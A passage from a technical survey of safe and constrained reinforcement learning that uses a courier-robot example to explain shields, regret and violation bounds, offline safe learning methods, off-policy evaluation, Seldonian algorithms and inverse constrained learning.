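| C-TRPO | Every policy within the limit, if updates are exact | A safe first policy and good cost estimates | Recovery steps and slow progress near the limit |
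| Safety layer | Next cost within the limit | A model of how actions change the cost | Violations when the slope is wrong, or no acceptable action |
| Control barrier function | Never leaves the safe set | The dynamics and a valid $h$ | Early braking, or a collision when the dynamics are wrong |
| Shield | Never leaves the safe set | Every possible transition | Blocked actions that were in fact safe, or no action left to allow |

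The first five methods limit an average and can learn without a model of the environment, but none can guarantee much about an untrained agent's first trips. The three filters can, but they require knowledge that builders often lack. A cautious model can also make a shield useless. If the designer lists a near-miss as possible on the slow route, however unlikely, then any ten trips could bring ten near-misses, when the daily allowance is three. No choice of routes is certain to stay within the allowance, so the shield blocks every route, even on the first trip.

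Filters can also hide an unsafe policy. The shielded courier still selects the fast route on all ten trips, so if the shield failed or someone removed it, the robot would have ten near-misses a day. Ordinary training won't correct this, because once the allowance is gone, the robot earns 4 whichever route it selects. Subtracting even a small amount from the reward for each substitution makes the robot prefer to select the slow route itself. The builder can check whether it has learned this by counting the substitutions during training and by testing the policy in a simulator with the filter switched off.

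## Learning in an unknown environment within the limits

Shields and control barrier functions need a designer who already knows the environment. Suppose instead that the courier robot starts on streets nobody has studied. It can learn how many near-misses a route causes only by taking that route, which puts people at risk. How much harm it does while learning depends on what it knows at the start.

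### Counting the harm done while learning

Suppose the agent learns over $K$ episodes and follows policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with $\pi^*$, the best policy within the limit:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_k)\big).$$

There are two ways to add up the cost above the limit:

$$V(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big),\qquad V_+(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\;J_C(\pi_k)-d\big).$$

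In $V$, an episode below the limit offsets part of the excess from an episode above it, while $V_+$ counts only the episodes above the limit. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) point out in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that a bound on $V_+$ implies one on $V$, but not the reverse.

The courier's oscillating multiplier shows how much $V$ and $V_+$ can differ. In every ten rounds the robot took the fast route in three and the slow route in seven. If each round lasts a day, the excess near-misses per trip add up to $3\times0.7-7\times0.3=0$, so $V$ is zero after every ten days. The regret is zero too, because the three fast days each earn 4.2 more per trip than the best safe policy and the seven slow days each earn 1.8 less. But $V_+$ rises by 2.1 every ten days as long as the robot keeps switching.

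The robot has no more near-misses in total than the best safe policy would. If the company paid a fixed sum for each one, $V$ would be a fair measure, but it understates the harm when a quiet day can't make up for a bad one. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle that crashes into a wall and drives very cautiously in the next episode. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) mentions automated anaesthesia, where a few severe overshoots can do irreversible damage.

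Even $V_+$ uses the expected cost of each policy, so an episode that goes over the limit by bad luck doesn't add to it.

### Optimistic and pessimistic learners

Suppose the courier knows that the slow route is safe, ignores the side route, and has taken the fast route $n$ times with a near-miss each time. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a 95% confidence radius of

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

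After 100 fast trips the radius is 0.136, so the true near-miss rate is plausibly anywhere from 0.864 to 1.

An optimistic learner plans with the lowest plausible near-miss rate for the fast route, 0.864. It takes that route on 0.3/0.864 = 34.7% of trips and exceeds the limit of 0.3 near-misses per trip by 0.047. A pessimistic learner plans with the highest plausible rate, which is 1 even before its first fast trip, so it never takes the fast route on more than 30% of trips.

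Optimism is useful because, if the confidence intervals are right, the optimistic learner never rules out the best policy. The price is a growing total of excess near-misses. If the robot starts with no fast trips and updates its radius after every trip, the totals are roughly these:

| Trips so far | Excess near-misses in total | Excess per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48 | 0.048 |
| 10,000 | 150 | 0.015 |
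| 100,000 | 470 | 0.005 |

The total grows with the square root of the number of trips, while the average excess shrinks towards zero.

Pessimism doesn't reduce the courier's reward here, but only because the fast route causes a near-miss on every trip. If it caused one on only half its trips, the best policy would take it 60% of the time and earn 7.6. A pessimistic robot would start by taking it 30% of the time and earn 5.8. After 100 fast trips it would reach 47% and earn 6.8, and after 1,000 it would reach 55% and earn 7.3.

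A pessimistic agent that also had no information about the slow route would have to assume a near-miss on every trip, whichever route it took, so it would find no policy acceptable. Müller and colleagues point out that, in general, exploring an unknown CMDP without violating its constraints requires further assumptions.

### Learning without a safe policy to start from

Efroni and colleagues analysed optimistic learners that know neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards and costs. They assume finitely many states and actions, episodes of fixed length and limits that some policy can meet. Two of their algorithms use optimistic estimates to solve a linear program over occupancy measures before every episode. For these, both the regret and $V_+$ grow no faster than $\sqrt K$ with high probability, ignoring logarithms. Two others adjust a multiplier, which takes less computation,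 but the analysis bounds only $V$ for them, not $V_+$. They left open whether multiplier methods could do better.

In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) proved a $\sqrt K$ bound on $V_+$ for an augmented Lagrangian method that takes a lot of computation. The 2024 paper gave the first such result for an efficient method that updates the policy and the multiplier together. The method adds an entropy reward and shrinks the multiplier at each step, as the last-iterate methods do, and its bound on $V_+$ is of order $K^{0.93}$.

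The $K^{0.93}$ bound is weak. Halving the average excess per episode takes about 20,000 times as many episodes under this bound, compared with four times as many under a $\sqrt K$ bound. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical settings are overly pessimistic, and they chose the settings for their simulations by trial and error. On a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps, their method settled while the ordinary one kept breaking the limit. Changing the ordinary method's learning rate altered how fast it oscillated but not how widely, as the courier's spring equations predict when both step sizes change together.

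Zuo and colleagues tighten the limit at first and relax it as the agent learns. A courier using this method might aim for 0.2 near-misses a trip at the start and move gradually towards 0.3. The safety margin shrinks in proportion to $t^{-1/6}$ after $t$ episodes, so halving it takes 64 times as many episodes. This gives a bound on $V_+$ that barely grows with $K$, but a regret of order $K^{5/6}$.

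The bound can still be very large, because the proof counts every episode before a certain point as a possible violation. Ignoring other constants, the number of these episodes grows with at least the ninth power of the episode length, which gives about two million for the five-step episodes in the paper's experiments.

In those experiments, on random problems with 20 states, they multiplied the margin by $10^{-5}$ because the theoretical value was too conservative. Their method kept violations near zero while two earlier methods oscillated, but without the regularisation it oscillated too. The experiments therefore support the regularisation more than the margin used to prove the theorem's bound.

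### Starting from a safe policy

With a safe policy to fall back on, an agent can learn without breaking the limit at all, with high probability. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, combine optimism about reward with pessimism about cost. Their OptPess-LP algorithm needs a policy strictly within the limit and that policy's expected cost. In each episode it does the following:

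1. Estimate rewards, costs and transitions from earlier episodes, then raise both the reward and the cost estimates by an amount that shrinks as data accumulate.
2. If the safe policy's raised cost estimate isn't yet below the halfway point between its known cost and the limit, run the safe policy.
3. Otherwise, use a linear program to find the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose raised cost estimate meets the limit.

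For the courier's slow route, the halfway point is 0.15. With the simple radius above, the robot would take the slow route 82 times before trying anything else. It would then take the fast route on about 18% of trips, and that share would rise toward 30% as its estimate for the slow route improved.

*DOPE* (2021) has a similar first phase, then plans with optimistic rewards and transitions but pessimistic costs. Liu and colleagues also give a multiplier method for an agent that knows a strictly safe policy exists and knows its cost, but doesn't know the policy itself. This method keeps $V$ below a constant, but it allows safe episodes to cancel out violations in others.

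The safe policy's margin, the gap between its expected cost and the limit, determines how fast the agent can explore. Let the safe policy cost $\beta$ and suppose a new policy might cost as much as $w$. The agent can run the new one in a share

$$\frac{d-\beta}{w-\beta}$$

of episodes and still average no more than $d$. If the courier falls back on the slow route, that allows 30% of trips on a route that might cause a near-miss every time. If its fallback already causes 0.2 near-misses a trip, the share is 12.5%, and at 0.29 it is 1.4%.

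Zuo and Stradi (October 2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, found the best possible dependence of regret on this margin. Let $m_0$ be the margin of the policy the agent starts with and $m^*$ the largest margin any policy has. Their algorithm first searches, without breaking the limit, for a policy with a margin of at least $m^*/2$, and only then pursues reward. Its regret is of order $\sqrt K/m^*+1/(m_0m^*)$, and they prove that no safe algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

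For a courier that starts at 0.29 near-misses a trip, $m_0$ is 0.01 and $m^*$ is 0.3. Ignoring constants, the new bound over 10,000 trips is about 670, compared with 10,000 for an algorithm that keeps returning to the policy its designer supplied. The courier does better because it learns early that the slow route is much safer than that policy.

The next table compares the bounds, omitting constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on problem size. All of them hold with high probability for finitely many states and actions.

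| Method | What must exist or be known | Regret | Cost above the limit | Can safe episodes cancel unsafe ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear program | Some policy meets the limit | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ | No |
| Efroni and colleagues, multiplier | Some policy is strictly within the limit | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ | Yes |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | Some policy is strictly within the limit | $K^{0.93}$ | $K^{0.93}$ | No |
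| Zuo and colleagues | Some policy is strictly within the limit | $K^{5/6}$ | Nearly constant | No |
| Liu and colleagues, OptPess-LP | A known safe policy and its cost | $\sqrt K/m_0$ | 0 | No |
| Zuo and Stradi | A known safe policy and a bound on its cost | $\sqrt K/m^*+1/(m_0m^*)$ | 0 | No |

### The price of strict compliance

Some builders care only about the policy at the end of training. They can ask for one that is within $\epsilon$ of the best reward and at most $\epsilon$ over the limit, or for one that isn't over the limit at all. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, give the number of learning episodes that each requires, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode:

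$$\text{approximate: }\frac{SAH^3}{\epsilon^2},\qquad\text{strict: }\frac{SAH^5}{\epsilon^2\,(m^*)^2}.$$

When small violations are allowed, the number of episodes needed equals the known lower bound for problems with no limit, so such a limit adds essentially no difficulty. Strict compliance takes $(H/m^*)^2$ times as many episodes. With $H = 10$ steps per episode and a largest margin of $m^* = 1$, that is 100 times as many.

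Strict compliance needs more data because a learner with imperfect estimates has to aim below the limit to be sure of meeting it. Each unit of this safety margin reduces reward by up to $H/m^*$, so to lose at most $\epsilon$, the learner must keep the margin within $\epsilon m^*/H$ and estimate its cost that precisely. For the courier, one near-miss is worth 6 in reward, so giving up 0.06 of reward per trip allows a margin of 0.01 near-misses. The robot therefore has to estimate its near-miss rate to within 0.01, whereas approximate compliance would tolerate an error of 0.06. The number of trips needed grows with the square of the precision, so strict compliance takes 36 times as many.

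Strict compliance is also harder for a learner with a simulator that can sample any action in any state. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves a lower bound with the same $1/(m^*)^2$ factor here, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives an algorithm whose sample bound has that factor for long-run averages.

### Learning a model of the environment

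These theorems rely on counting visits to each state. A robot arm may never visit exactly the same state twice, so it has to generalise from nearby ones, which requires an assumption about how quickly costs or dynamics change across states.

Suppose the courier gets a new route whose near-miss rate depends on the departure time and changes by at most 0.1 an hour. After many trips at 5:00, the robot measures a rate of 0.05. It can then safely leave as late as 7:30, when the rate is at most 0.3, the limit. At 7:30 it measures 0.2, so 8:30 is also safe to try. At 8:30 it measures 0.3, so it cannot certify any later time. The times it has certified form a safe set, which grows as the robot gathers data near the set's edge.

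A Gaussian process is a statistical model that can estimate which points are probably safe. It predicts the cost at every point and gives a standard deviation, which is smaller near points with data. The safe set contains the points where the predicted cost plus a few standard deviations is within the limit. The designer chooses the kernel, a function that determines how smooth the cost is assumed to be.

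A safe set can miss good options. If the new route's rate peaks at 0.35 at 9:00 and falls to 0.1 by noon, the robot never learns that noon is safe, because it would first have to try the route at unsafe times.

Model predictive control uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. To allow for uncertainty, the plan has to be safe under every plausible model. Suppose a robot is moving at 2 m/s and its braking deceleration is known only to be between 0.8 and 1.2 m/s². It needs between 1.7 and 2.5 metres to stop, so the controller has to leave 2.5 metres. Unlike the safety layer, the controller can start braking in time, but it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

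Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, replace the dynamics model with a classifier trained on demonstrations, which predicts whether a short sequence of actions will end in a violation. At each decision the planner samples many sequences, then repeatedly keeps those with the lowest predicted risk and samples new ones around them. Zhang and Guo report better results than earlier methods on simulated robots, but the classifier has no guarantee.

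World models are neural networks that learn to predict what happens next, so an agent can practise in imagined episodes that harm no one. LAMBDA (As and colleagues, 2022) estimates cost by approximating the worst case over several plausible models. SafeDreamer (2024) also trains with a learned world model. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes both among the methods that ensure safety only once training has converged.

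### Checking a policy against many sampled models

Vignola and colleagues aim for safety in every episode. The exact requirement would be that a policy meets the limit under the worst plausible dynamics, which is usually impossible to compute. They draw a finite number $M$ of possible dynamics from a Gaussian process instead and require the policy to meet the limit in every one. Each episode has four steps:

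1. Adjust the sampled models so that they stay within the current confidence intervals.
2. Find the policy with the highest predicted reward that meets a slightly tightened limit in all $M$ models and visits enough uncertain states.
3. Run that policy and add the data to the Gaussian process.
4. Stop when no safe policy visits enough uncertain states, and return the best policy that meets the tightened limit.

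Earlier methods often add a bonus for exploring, which is hard to tune. Here exploration is a constraint, and the constraint has no effect when the highest-reward policy is already informative enough.

The safety theorem needs at least one sample to be close to the true dynamics everywhere. If the dynamics have $d_x$ dimensions and lie within a distance $B$ of the designer's initial guess, the required number for a confidence of $1-\delta$ is

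$$M\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log\!\big(1-e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\phi)}\big)},$$

where $\phi\ge0$ grows as the required closeness gets stricter. With four dimensions, 95% confidence and $\phi=0$, this is about 9,000 models for $B=2$ and 200 million for $B=3$. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and say that far fewer samples are enough in practice. The practical version therefore doesn't inherit the guarantee.

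They tested the method on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, with five runs each. The method stayed within the limit in every episode and came close to the best possible return. A version that checked the limit only on the average model broke the limit in both tasks. On the pendulum, the method also learned faster than ActSafe, an earlier algorithm that spent its first three or five episodes only exploring.

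They also tested a neural network version on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres to a goal, choosing actions 60 times a second. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions. After initial training on recorded drives, the car improved its reward and stayed safe while learning, whereas a version that used only the average cost estimate had higher costs. This is encouraging evidence from a physical system, but it comes from three runs with one car and one kind of obstacle. The method also needs someone to reset the car after each episode.

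### When the assumptions fail

A starting policy that the designer believes is safe may not be. Suppose the designer gives the courier robot the side route as its fallback, believing that it causes 0.1 near-misses a trip, when the true rate is 0.5. OptPess-LP leaves its fallback only when the raised cost estimate falls below 0.2, so the robot will almost certainly take the side route forever and exceed the limit by 0.2 near-misses a trip. Its data soon show that the fallback is unsafe, but the algorithm has no rule for that case, so the designer has to add an alarm.

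If the cost is less smooth than the designer assumed, the agent can leave the safe set without warning. If a school opens at 8:00 and the near-miss rate on the new route jumps from 0.2 to 0.6, the courier's measurements at 7:30 would still certify an 8:30 departure as safe. A designer who assumes less smoothness protects against such jumps, but the safe set then grows more slowly. If the designer allowed for changes of 0.5 an hour, the first measurement would certify departures only until 5:30.

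Uncertainty estimates can also be too narrow. Suppose the courier makes its first 100 fast trips on quiet Sunday mornings and has ten near-misses. Its pessimistic estimate is 0.1 + 0.136 = 0.236, which is under the limit, so it always takes the fast route. On weekdays it then has a near-miss on every trip. The formula for the radius is valid only if future trips resemble past ones. Neural network ensembles, like those on the race car, have no guarantee even then.

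A developer can test the estimates by counting how often new observations fall outside the predicted ranges. If 95% ranges miss much more than 5% of observations, the agent should return to its starting policy until someone finds the cause.

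## Training from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent trains only on existing records, such as those from months of the courier robot's trips. It harms nobody while it learns, but it can't try an action to check its estimate of the reward or cost.

Suppose the records cover 1,000 trips. On 900 the robot took the slow route without a near-miss, and on 100 it took the fast route and had a near-miss each time. It never took the side route. A neural network critic could still give that route any estimate, such as a reward of 12 and no near-misses. A robot learning on the street would try the side route and correct the estimate, but an offline robot would keep choosing it because it can't collect new data. Training makes this worse because it searches for the actions with the highest estimates, which are often overestimates.

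Small errors also matter more for costs. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that minor errors in value estimates rarely hurt ordinary offline learning, but with a cost limit they can make a policy too risky or too cautious. If the courier's critic put the fast route's near-miss rate at 0.8 instead of 1, training with an adjustable multiplier would lead the robot to take that route on 37.5% of trips on average, and the excess would go unnoticed because training includes no new trips.

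### Why staying close to the records isn't enough

One remedy is to limit the estimated cost and also require the policy to stay close to the recorded behaviour, but these requirements can conflict, as Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) explain in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the records come from a reckless robot that took the fast route on half its trips. A new policy within a KL divergence of 0.01 of the old one must still take that route on at least 43% of trips, so it can't meet the limit of 0.3. Deleting the unsafe trips removes the conflict but leaves only slow trips, and the robot earns 4.

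### Treating unfamiliar actions as costly

Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), the method that Xu and colleagues propose, assigns high costs to actions that the records lack:

1. Train a generative model on the recorded actions, and use it to flag actions that don't resemble them.
2. Train the cost critic as usual, but raise its estimates for flagged actions above the limit $d$. Xu and colleagues aim for $1.5d$.
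3. Train the reward critic to count future reward only when the next action's estimated cost is within the limit:

$$Q_R(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{Q_C(s',a')\le d\}\,Q_R(s',a')\big].$$

4. Train the policy to maximise the estimated reward, again counting only actions within the limit.

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

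For the courier, the side route gets an estimated cost of about 0.45 and the fast route keeps its cost of 1. Only the slow route meets the limit, so the robot earns 4. CPQ applies the limit to each action separately, so it can't find the mix of routes that earns 5.8. It also requires nonnegative rewards, as Xu and colleagues assume. If every route had a negative reward, forbidden actions would score highest because CPQ gives them a value of zero.

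### Correcting how often each action occurs

*COptiDICE* (2022) returns to occupancy measures. Let $\rho_D$ be the occupancy measure of the records and $w(s,a)=\rho(s,a)/\rho_D(s,a)$ the factor by which a new policy would change each entry. The method builds on OptiDICE, an earlier method without cost limits, whose derivation *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out. With a cost limit added, the problem is

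$$\max_{w\ge0}\sum_{s,a}\rho_D(s,a)\big[w(s,a)\,r(s,a)-\alpha f(w(s,a))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}\rho_D(s,a)\,w(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d,$$

together with the flow equations for $w\rho_D$. The convex function $f$ penalises weights far from 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The recorded transitions stand in for the unknown transition probabilities.

In the courier's records, weighting fast trips by 3 and slow trips by 0.78 gives the best mix, 30% fast and 70% slow. The side route can't receive any weight because it never appears in the records. With $f(w)=(w-1)^2/2$, this mix remains optimal for any $\alpha$ up to 2.7. At $\alpha=5$, the penalty keeps the robot so close to the old behaviour that it takes the fast route on only 21% of trips and earns 5.25.

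### Asking for a reward and a cost

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) treats control as a prediction problem. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, reads the most recent steps of an episode. Each step includes the total reward and total cost from that point to the end, and the network learns to predict the recorded action. In use, the operator supplies the desired totals and can change the cost limit without retraining.

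If each day of ten trips is an episode, the courier's records contain 100 days. About six of them should have exactly three near-misses, and each of those days earned 58, so an operator who asks for 58 with three near-misses could get 5.8 per trip. No recorded day earned 58 without a near-miss. Training prepares for such impossible requests by including copies of the best-paid day within the requested cost, relabelled with the requested totals. Requests outside the range of the records remain a problem. *SaFormer*, a similar method, could hardly meet cost limits below those in its data by offline training alone.

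This kind of method can also learn to repeat choices that turned out well only by luck. Suppose the records did contain side trips, and the operator asked for a reward of 6 without a near-miss. Every recorded trip with that outcome would be a side trip that happened to go well, so the network would choose the side route and have a near-miss half the time. Hu and colleagues rule this out in their theory by assuming a nearly deterministic environment.

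### Staying where safety is still possible

FISOR, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2024, aims for no violations at all. It first identifies the feasible region, the states from which some policy can avoid every future violation. In Keswani, Kumar and colleagues' *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), which builds on FISOR, a safe state has $h(s)=-1$ and an unsafe one $h(s)=25$. A hazard critic then learns

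$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\big(h(s),\,V_h(s')\big),$$

where $V_h(s')$ approximates the lowest hazard among the recorded actions in the next state. A state counts as feasible if $V_h$ is at most 0. In feasible states the policy maximises reward while remaining feasible, and elsewhere it minimises the violation.

The value 25 affects how far ahead of a violation the critic marks a state as infeasible. If a violation is unavoidable in $n$ steps, the formula gives $V_h=26\gamma^n-1$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the state counts as feasible when the violation is more than 324 steps away. With 1 in place of 25, the threshold would be 68 steps.

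The feasible region also depends on what the records contain. The earlier robot needs 2 metres to stop at full braking power. If it never used more than half that power in the records, the critic treats a collision as unavoidable when a pedestrian is less than 4 metres ahead.

FISOR trains its policy by imitating recorded actions, each weighted by $e^{A/\tau}$, where $A$ is an estimated advantage and $\tau$ a temperature. At $\tau=0.5$, overestimating an advantage by 1 multiplies the weight by 7.4. Keswani and colleagues replace the weights with gradient steps on the critics, which makes the policy less sensitive to such errors. They report meeting the cost limit on every task they evaluated.

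### How often the methods miss the limit

Liu, Guo and colleagues built the standard benchmark from 38 simulated tasks in robot control and driving. They recorded over 75,000 episodes by training safe learning algorithms under many cost limits, so the data include both safe and unsafe behaviour. Hu and colleagues later compared nine methods on the same tasks with a cost limit of 10. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's average cost exceeded the limit.

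| Method | Robot tasks over the limit, Liu and colleagues | All tasks over the limit, Hu and colleagues | Average reward, Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate all episodes | 22 of 29 | – | – |
| Imitate only safe episodes | 6 of 29 | 1 of 38 | 0.41 |
| CPQ | 18 of 29 | 11 of 38 | 0.20 |
| COptiDICE | 21 of 29 | 24 of 38 | 0.31 |
| CDT | 15 of 29 | 15 of 38 | 0.51 |
| FISOR | – | 5 of 38 | 0.38 |
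| QPT | – | 0 of 38 | 0.53 |

Rewards are scaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest observed for each task. The averages include reward earned while over the limit, which makes CDT look better. Imitating the safe episodes met the limit more often than CPQ, COptiDICE, CDT or FISOR, and earned more reward than all of these except CDT.

QPT, Hu and colleagues' own method, trains a transformer like CDT's with the help of reward and cost critics. When choosing an action, it generates candidates for several targets, discards those whose predicted cost is too high, and takes the one with the highest predicted reward.

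Its perfect record calls for some caution. Hu and colleagues ran the trained policies in the simulator and reported the highest-reward configuration that met the limit. Someone with only a dataset can't choose that way. On four tasks, their results for the baselines CPQ and COptiDICE match to the last digit those that Liu, Guo and colleagues published as averages over limits of 20, 40 and 80. Hu and colleagues may therefore not have rerun these baselines at a limit of 10.

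Averages over tasks can hide failures on individual tasks. *DexDICE* (2026) tests a method that learns from ten high-reward and ten safe episodes alongside the full dataset. The method's average cost was within the limit for all three groups of tasks, but its cost exceeded the limit on 7 of the 38 tasks.

Results also depend on the quality of the data. When Liu, Guo and colleagues removed the high-reward episodes from the low-cost half of the data, costs usually rose on one family of robot tasks. They also relabelled up to 10% of unsafe episodes as safe and high-reward to simulate recording errors. Several methods then had much lower reward and higher cost, including CPQ on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

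### Testing a policy on old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's cost before anyone runs it, using records from a different policy. The simplest method, importance sampling, weights each recorded trip by how likely its choices are under the new policy relative to the policy that made them.

Suppose the courier's new policy takes the fast route on 30% of trips, while the old policy took it on 10%. Each fast trip then gets a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each slow trip gets 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. Only the 100 fast trips had near-misses, so the estimated cost is 100 × 3/1,000 = 0.30 per trip.

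That is exactly the limit, but the estimate is uncertain. The weighted cost is 3 on a tenth of the trips and 0 on the rest, which gives a standard deviation of 0.9 and a standard error of $0.9/\sqrt{1000}\approx0.028$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is therefore

$$0.30+1.645\times0.028\approx0.35,$$

and the policy fails the test. For a policy with a fast share of $x$, the bound is about $1.156x$. The largest share that passes is about 26%, with a reward of 5.56.

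This calculation assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed. Hoeffding's inequality needs only a bounded range, but it gives a wider margin.

| Recorded trips | Largest fast share that passes, normal approximation | Reward | Largest fast share that passes, Hoeffding | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 5.21 | 13% | 4.81 |
| 1,000 | 26% | 5.56 | 22% | 5.30 |
| 10,000 | 29% | 5.72 | 27% | 5.60 |

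*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that strict confidence intervals are usually too pessimistic, so researchers use normal approximations instead. These approximations can fail badly when the old policy rarely took an action. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) points out that the variance is also estimated from the same weighted data. If the robot's old policy took the fast route on an average of one trip in a thousand, about 37% of 1,000-trip records would contain no fast trips. The estimated cost and its standard error would then both be 0, and a policy that always takes the fast route would pass the safety check.

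The side route causes the same problem in the actual records. A policy that always takes it gives every recorded trip a weight of 0, so its estimated cost is 0 although its true cost is 0.5. The weights should average about 1, but here they average 0. A test therefore has to reject any policy that uses actions missing from the records.

In longer tasks, the weights multiply. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) explains that confidence bounds depend on the largest weight or on the average squared weight. For one courier trip at a 30% fast share, the average squared weight is 1.44. If the builder weights whole days of ten trips, the average rises to about 40, so 1,000 recorded days provide about as much information as 25. For episodes of 100 trips, it is about $10^{16}$, and no realistic dataset is large enough.

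A model of the costs can reduce the uncertainty. The fast route causes at most one near-miss per trip, and the slow route's rate is below 0.0033 with 95% confidence because 900 slow trips had none. With these two bounds, the builder could approve up to 29.8% of trips on the fast route. In longer tasks, this approach also needs an accurate model of how states change. Doubly robust estimators combine a model with importance weights.

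### Algorithms that can decline to answer

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed how to compute a lower confidence bound on a policy's return from another policy's records. A later paper, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019), made such a test part of the learning algorithm. The user defines a measure $g$ that is positive when behaviour is unacceptable, and chooses a tolerated failure probability $\delta$. If $a(D)$ is the policy that the algorithm returns from data $D$, the requirement is

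$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le0\big)\ge1-\delta.$$

For the courier, $g$ is the expected cost minus 0.3, and $\delta$ is 0.05. Algorithms that meet this requirement are called Seldonian, after a fictional character. A typical one works in three steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a candidate policy that should earn a high reward and is likely to pass the test.
3. Compute a confidence bound on $g$ from the other part. Return the candidate if the bound is at most 0, and otherwise return "no solution found".

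If the algorithm finds no solution, the company keeps its old policy. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on reasonable but false assumptions, such as the courier's normal approximation.

The split matters because searching for the largest share that passes, as in the table above, uses the test data to choose the policy. If the courier's builder keeps 500 trips for the test, a candidate with a 25% fast share passes only about half the time, because the number of fast trips in the test data varies by chance. A candidate with a 20% share passes about 97% of the time and earns 5.2.

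Testing another candidate after one fails weakens the guarantee. If each unsafe candidate has a 5% chance of passing on fresh data, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes, where the policy calculates how much insulin to inject before a meal. The constraint was that a new policy must not make low blood sugar more common than it was under the old one. A standard algorithm that penalised low blood sugar only through its reward often returned policies that violated this constraint. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the old policy with one to five months of data. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, used a $\delta$ of 0.05 and reported that the algorithm sometimes returned no new policy. *Reinforcement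 Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same procedure to language models.

Comparing with the old policy helps when nobody can name an acceptable limit, but the new policy may be no safer than the old one. If the old courier had a near-miss on half its trips, a new one could do the same and still pass. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) also compares with a baseline, on every objective, and assumes that a single known policy collected all the data. Company records often come from several drivers or software versions, so the builder may have to estimate the old action probabilities. If the old robot took the fast route 8% of the time and the builder assumes 10%, the weights on fast trips are too small and the estimated cost is a fifth too low. The 26% policy would appear to cost about 0.21 and would pass easily, and so would a policy with a true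 cost of 0.32.

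## Learning the cost function from demonstrations and judgments

Every method so far assumes that someone can attach a cost to each step, but some requirements are hard to write as a formula. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) gives the example of uncomfortable manoeuvres by a self-driving car, which people judge differently. The builder can instead learn the cost function from demonstrations by experts who already behave safely or from people's judgments of recorded behaviour.

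### What an expert's choices rule out

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Any given behaviour fits many reward functions, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning narrows the problem. As *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the builder supplies the reward and the algorithm infers only the constraints.

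Suppose a human rider made the courier's deliveries before the robot did and always took the side route. The fast route gives 4 more reward, so if she cares only about reward, something must have kept her off it. The slow route gives 2 less reward than the side route, so she would have avoided it whether or not it was forbidden. Her trips are therefore evidence that the fast route is forbidden, but not evidence about whether the slow route is.

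Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this reasoning into a calculation. They assume that the expert chooses among the allowed trajectories with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R(\tau)}$, where $R(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total reward and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the best one. If $C$ is the set of forbidden behaviour and $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N$ are the demonstrations, their probability is

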